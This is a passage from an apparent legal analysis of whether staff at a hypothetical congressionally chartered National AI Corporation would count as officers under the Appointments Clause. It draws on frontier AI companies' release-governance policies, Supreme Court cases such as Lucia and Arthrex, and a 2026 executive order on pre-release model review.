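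Google DeepMind relies more on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after a corporate governance body accepts the written case that the model is safe enough.

Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centers on Risk Reports, in which the company explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

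Anthropic's board and its trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on what the company calls marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite. A marginal risk argument holds that a model adds little danger because competitors already sell models that are just as dangerous. The trust's other powers over safety are weaker. Since April, it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers, according to a log of policy changes from Anthropic (2026).

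Stopping a training run takes less agreement than releasing a model. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if its policy does not require it. In practice, that leaves the decision with management.

No single person is supposed to control a model's weights. Under security plans that Anthropic described in 2024, an engineer who needed the weights would get temporary access only after using a hardware key, giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Anthropic's current policy recommends that by the time AI systems can do the work of a top research team, every developer should have controls that prevent even its chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use.

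All of these arrangements depend on company policies, which management can change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. At a federal company, an amendment that turned advice into a veto might make the advisers officers, so someone would have to check each new version against the Appointments Clause. A body like Anthropic's trust would be a problem from the start because its members choose their own successors. If they could veto a federal company's releases, privately chosen people would share in a government decision.

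### Nine posts at a chartered corporation

Suppose Congress charters a National AI Corporation to build models for defense, science and paying customers. The charter places it outside every department, under nine directors whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The board may train, sell and release models, sign contracts, hire staff and set their duties. The charter mentions no posts below the board, so the board creates them in its bylaws.

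The corporation is part of the government, and every post except the contractor's is continuing. A strict court might still hold that posts that appear only in bylaws were not established by law. The table is based on the assumption that the board's statutory power to hire is enough to establish them, and it shows whether each person has significant authority.

| Post | Facts that matter | Power to bind | Importance of functions | Final, binding decisions | How firm |
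|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Signs contracts worth up to $5 billion and can stop a training run, without a board vote | Officer | Officer | Probably an officer | Fairly firm |
| Chief scientist | Chooses research projects, though the chief executive can overrule the choice | Probably an employee | Doubtful | Employee | Weak |
| Head of security | Guards the weights under the board's rules, while the board decides which outsiders get copies | Employee | Probably an employee | Employee | Fairly firm |
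| Release official | Decides alone whether a model is safe enough to publish | Probably an officer | Probably an officer | Probably an officer | Weak |
| Safety panel that advises | Gives an opinion that the release official may ignore | Employees | Employees | Employees | Firm |
| Same panel with a binding veto | Can stop any model's publication, and nobody can overrule it | Probably officers | Officers | Probably officers | Moderate |
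| Team lead | Assigns work and runs experiments within a budget | Employee | Employee | Employee | Firm |
| Researcher | Trains and studies models as the team lead directs | Employee | Employee | Employee | Firm |
| Outside contractor | Tests one model for a fixed fee and reports the results | Not an officer | Not an officer | Not an officer | Firm |

Justice Thomas's definition has no column in the table because it doesn't distinguish among the permanent staff. He would ask whether a post carries a continuing statutory duty, however minor. If duties in the bylaws count as statutory because a statute authorized the bylaws, both the chief executive and the researcher are officers. Otherwise, neither is an officer under his definition. That second result might not help the corporation, because Thomas also thinks that Congress must create offices, and he might regard a powerful post that exists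 only in bylaws as unlawful.

The chief executive is probably an officer, mainly because the post's contracts commit the government to spending far more than James Maurice, the agent of fortifications, ever handled. But no modern court has decided whether business decisions of this kind amount to significant authority.

The chief scientist's status is harder to determine. The whole company may follow the chief scientist's judgment about which methods will work, but influence is not legal authority, and choosing an experiment changes nobody's rights. But the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) excludes internal work only if it involves no significant policymaking. Choosing between two ways to train a model is a technical matter, while abandoning research on defending power grids looks more like policy in a corporation that Congress created partly for defense. A cautious lawyer would let the chief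 scientist make the first decision and send the second to the board.

A researcher is an employee, however valuable the research. A researcher who reports a colleague for breaking safety rules, as Anthropic's internal reporting policy allows its staff to do, is still an employee, because reporting a possible violation does not decide anything.

The head of security remains an employee rather than an officer as long as the board decides which outsiders get copies of the weights, because approving a colleague's access is an internal matter.

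### What moves a post across the line

The release official's status depends on where the power to release a model comes from. If the charter provided that "the Release Administrator shall decide whether the corporation may publish a model," Congress would have given the power directly to the post, and its holder would very likely be an officer under every definition, including Thomas's. If the charter gave the decision to the board and the official only prepared the papers for a vote, the official would be an employee.

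In the example, the board delegates its power through a bylaw. Delegation is common in government, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the law generally presumes it is allowed. The corporation's lawyers could compare the official to a deputy marshal, who acts for a superior. But a permanent bylaw that lets one person decide every release closely resembles the regulations that gave the SEC's judges their powers, and those judges were officers. The argument for employee status would be stronger if the board set the standards for release, decided the difficult cases itself and delegated the routine ones in writing, one at a time.

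The definitions also treat discretion differently. Suppose the board's standard required the official to publish any model that scored below 20 on a test of hacking ability and withhold any other. Under OLC's 2025 account, the official would probably be an employee, because the board made the important choice. Under the 2007 account, which does not require discretion, the official might still be an officer.

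An AI company would struggle to write such a standard anyway. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds now required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Its current policy does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead calls for developers to make a strong argument for safety. If the board lets the release official judge whether that argument is good enough, it has delegated a great deal of discretion.

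A deadline can blur the usually clear difference between advice and a veto. Suppose the safety panel's objection blocks a release unless the board rejects the objection within 14 days. If the board is too busy or divided to act, the objection takes effect. This resembles the SEC judges' decisions, which became final when the commission declined to review them, so the panel's members might well be officers. Congress could more safely give the panel some influence by requiring the board to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the panel's advice.

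### Why a superior's review is not enough

Letting the board overturn the release official's decisions would not avoid the problem. As *Braidwood* showed, such review helps to make someone an inferior officer, not an employee, and an inferior officer still needs a valid appointment.

In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court considered the status of military judges whose rulings another executive-branch court could review. A Senate-confirmed official, the Judge Advocate General, set their procedures and could remove them from judicial duty without giving a reason. The Court concluded from this supervision that the judges were inferior officers, but it did not conclude that they were employees.

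The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the patent judges in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), a method that is valid only for inferior officers. Yet no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions on challenges to patents. The Supreme Court held that this unreviewable power was incompatible with their appointment. It fixed the problem by letting the director of the patent office, whom the Senate confirms, review their decisions. The judges remained officers, and their existing appointments were now adequate.

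If nobody can overrule the safety panel's veto, the panel has the same defect as the patent judges in *Arthrex*, and its members are probably principal officers who need Senate confirmation. If the board can overrule the members and dismiss them at will, they are probably inferior officers, and Congress could let the board appoint them. The board would not have to review every veto, because in both *Arthrex* and *Braidwood* it was enough that a superior could choose to review a decision. The members would be employees rather than officers only if Congress took away the veto.

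### The federal review of new models

The case for treating the release official as an officer is weak partly because private companies also publish models. A federal law requiring approval before release would remove much of that doubt. The government came close to imposing such a requirement in 2026, though not by passing a law.

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several departments to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select the partners. The order states that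 this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval. Lawfare reported that one concern about an earlier draft, which had a 90-day window, was that a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

The voluntary label soon looked doubtful. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, reports that a federal directive to Anthropic came ten days after the order and three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

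Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," the Miami Herald reported. Altman also wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model," according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

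An official confirmed that the administration had finished the details of the review by August 3 (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House had no plans to publish them, according to Forlini (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), and they were still unpublished when Conner wrote about them on October 13 (2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In late September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a separate joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball took this to mean that the country would continue to rely on self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

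The order gives nobody the power to refuse a release, but critics say it works as a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order established involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress calls the system "voluntary" in name only. What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 is good evidence for their view, but those actions went beyond the order. The Center for American Progress describes the action against Anthropic as a use of export controls, a separate legal power.

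The distinction matters for the Appointments Clause. Under the order's terms, Altman makes a private decision when OpenAI submits a model for review, and he remains a private person even if he follows every government suggestion. On the government's side, the question is who actually approves the customers. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate has confirmed. If Lutnick made the decisions, his appointment would not be the problem, though a challenger could still ask what law authorized the decisions. If a White House adviser without an office made them, a court might reason as Judge Chutkan did about Elon Musk and look at the power the adviser actually exercised. OpenAI's agreement to the arrangement would make that claim harder to win.

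If Congress went further and made approval compulsory, an outside official who could refuse a release would resemble a licensing officer and would almost certainly need a valid appointment. The release official at the National AI Corporation, though, might have less power than before, because someone who signs a request for another agency's permission decides very little. That official would be even more clearly an employee if the agency examined each model carefully and often refused permission.

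By contrast, the release official would very probably be an officer if the law let the corporation approve its own models on national security grounds and the board left that judgment to the official. Unlike an ordinary company's decision to launch a product, that judgment would be governmental.

### Drafting choices and their costs

Congress could keep nearly everyone below the board an employee by limiting their duties. The board would vote on every publication, every very large contract and every decision to give outsiders the weights, and the staff would prepare the papers. This is the best arrangement for recruiting, because the company could hire an expert who starts work the next day. But it would make the company harder to run, because nine part-time directors would have to decide quickly on technical questions they might not understand. If they approved whatever the staff sent them,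 a court might conclude that the staff were really deciding. The safety panel would also have to give up its veto, which some legislators may regard as the most valuable part of the design.

Another option is to create a full-time Release Administrator whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Staff could still join quickly as employees, because the administrator would make the final decisions. But appointing the administrator might take months, while a private laboratory could fill the same job much faster. Releases might also stop if the administrator resigned.

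Congress can prepare for a vacancy by naming a deputy to serve temporarily. The Fourth Circuit has reasoned that someone who temporarily performs a principal officer's duties is only an inferior officer, and so does not need Senate confirmation. The charter should provide for temporary service itself, in case the general vacancies law does not cover the corporation.

An easier precaution is to appoint staff whose status is doubtful as officers, without waiting for a court to decide. The SEC did this only on November 30, 2017, the day after the Justice Department changed sides in *Lucia*. The commissioners, who together count as the head of a department, ratified the appointments of all five administrative law judges and told them to reconsider their earlier actions in pending cases.

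The commission ratified the judges' appointments in a single order, but the earlier decision against Raymond Lucia still did not stand. In 2018 the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing before a different judge or the commission itself, because Cameron Elliot had already heard the case. The Court declined to decide whether the ratification was valid. That August the commission approved the appointments again and offered new hearings in its pending cases. It could have avoided most of that work if the commissioners had properly appointed the judges originally.

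The National AI Corporation could avoid the SEC's mistake if one sentence in its charter let the board appoint the chief executive, the release official and the members of any panel with a veto. The sentence should use the word "appoint." In *Braidwood*, the statute let a health agency's director "convene" the panel. After years of litigation, the Court found that the Secretary could choose the members, but it had to combine the statute with a 1966 reorganization plan that Congress ratified in 1984.

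This need not slow recruiting much. The board cannot delegate the appointment itself, but recruiters can find candidates, interview them and negotiate terms. According to OLC, subordinates may do most of this work as long as the department head approves the choice. The board could therefore approve several appointments in one short meeting. If Congress placed the corporation inside the Commerce Department, the Secretary would have to approve them instead, and a candidate with another offer might not wait.

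Legislators who want independent experts on the safety panel could also let a scientific body suggest names, though the board should remain free to choose someone else. The Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), under which the President had to consider six judges recommended by a judicial body before filling three seats on a sentencing commission.

Besides the vote, each person appointed as an officer must take an oath and receive a commission, and strong protection against dismissal may become harder to defend. These burdens are modest for a dozen senior people, but imposing them on thousands of researchers whose status is not in serious doubt would be wasteful. For the senior posts, the corporation could use the procedure as a precaution and still argue later that it was unnecessary.

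The board should make the appointments before anyone uses the powers. The SEC could hold Lucia's hearing again, but if an invalidly appointed official publishes a model's weights, a later vote cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.
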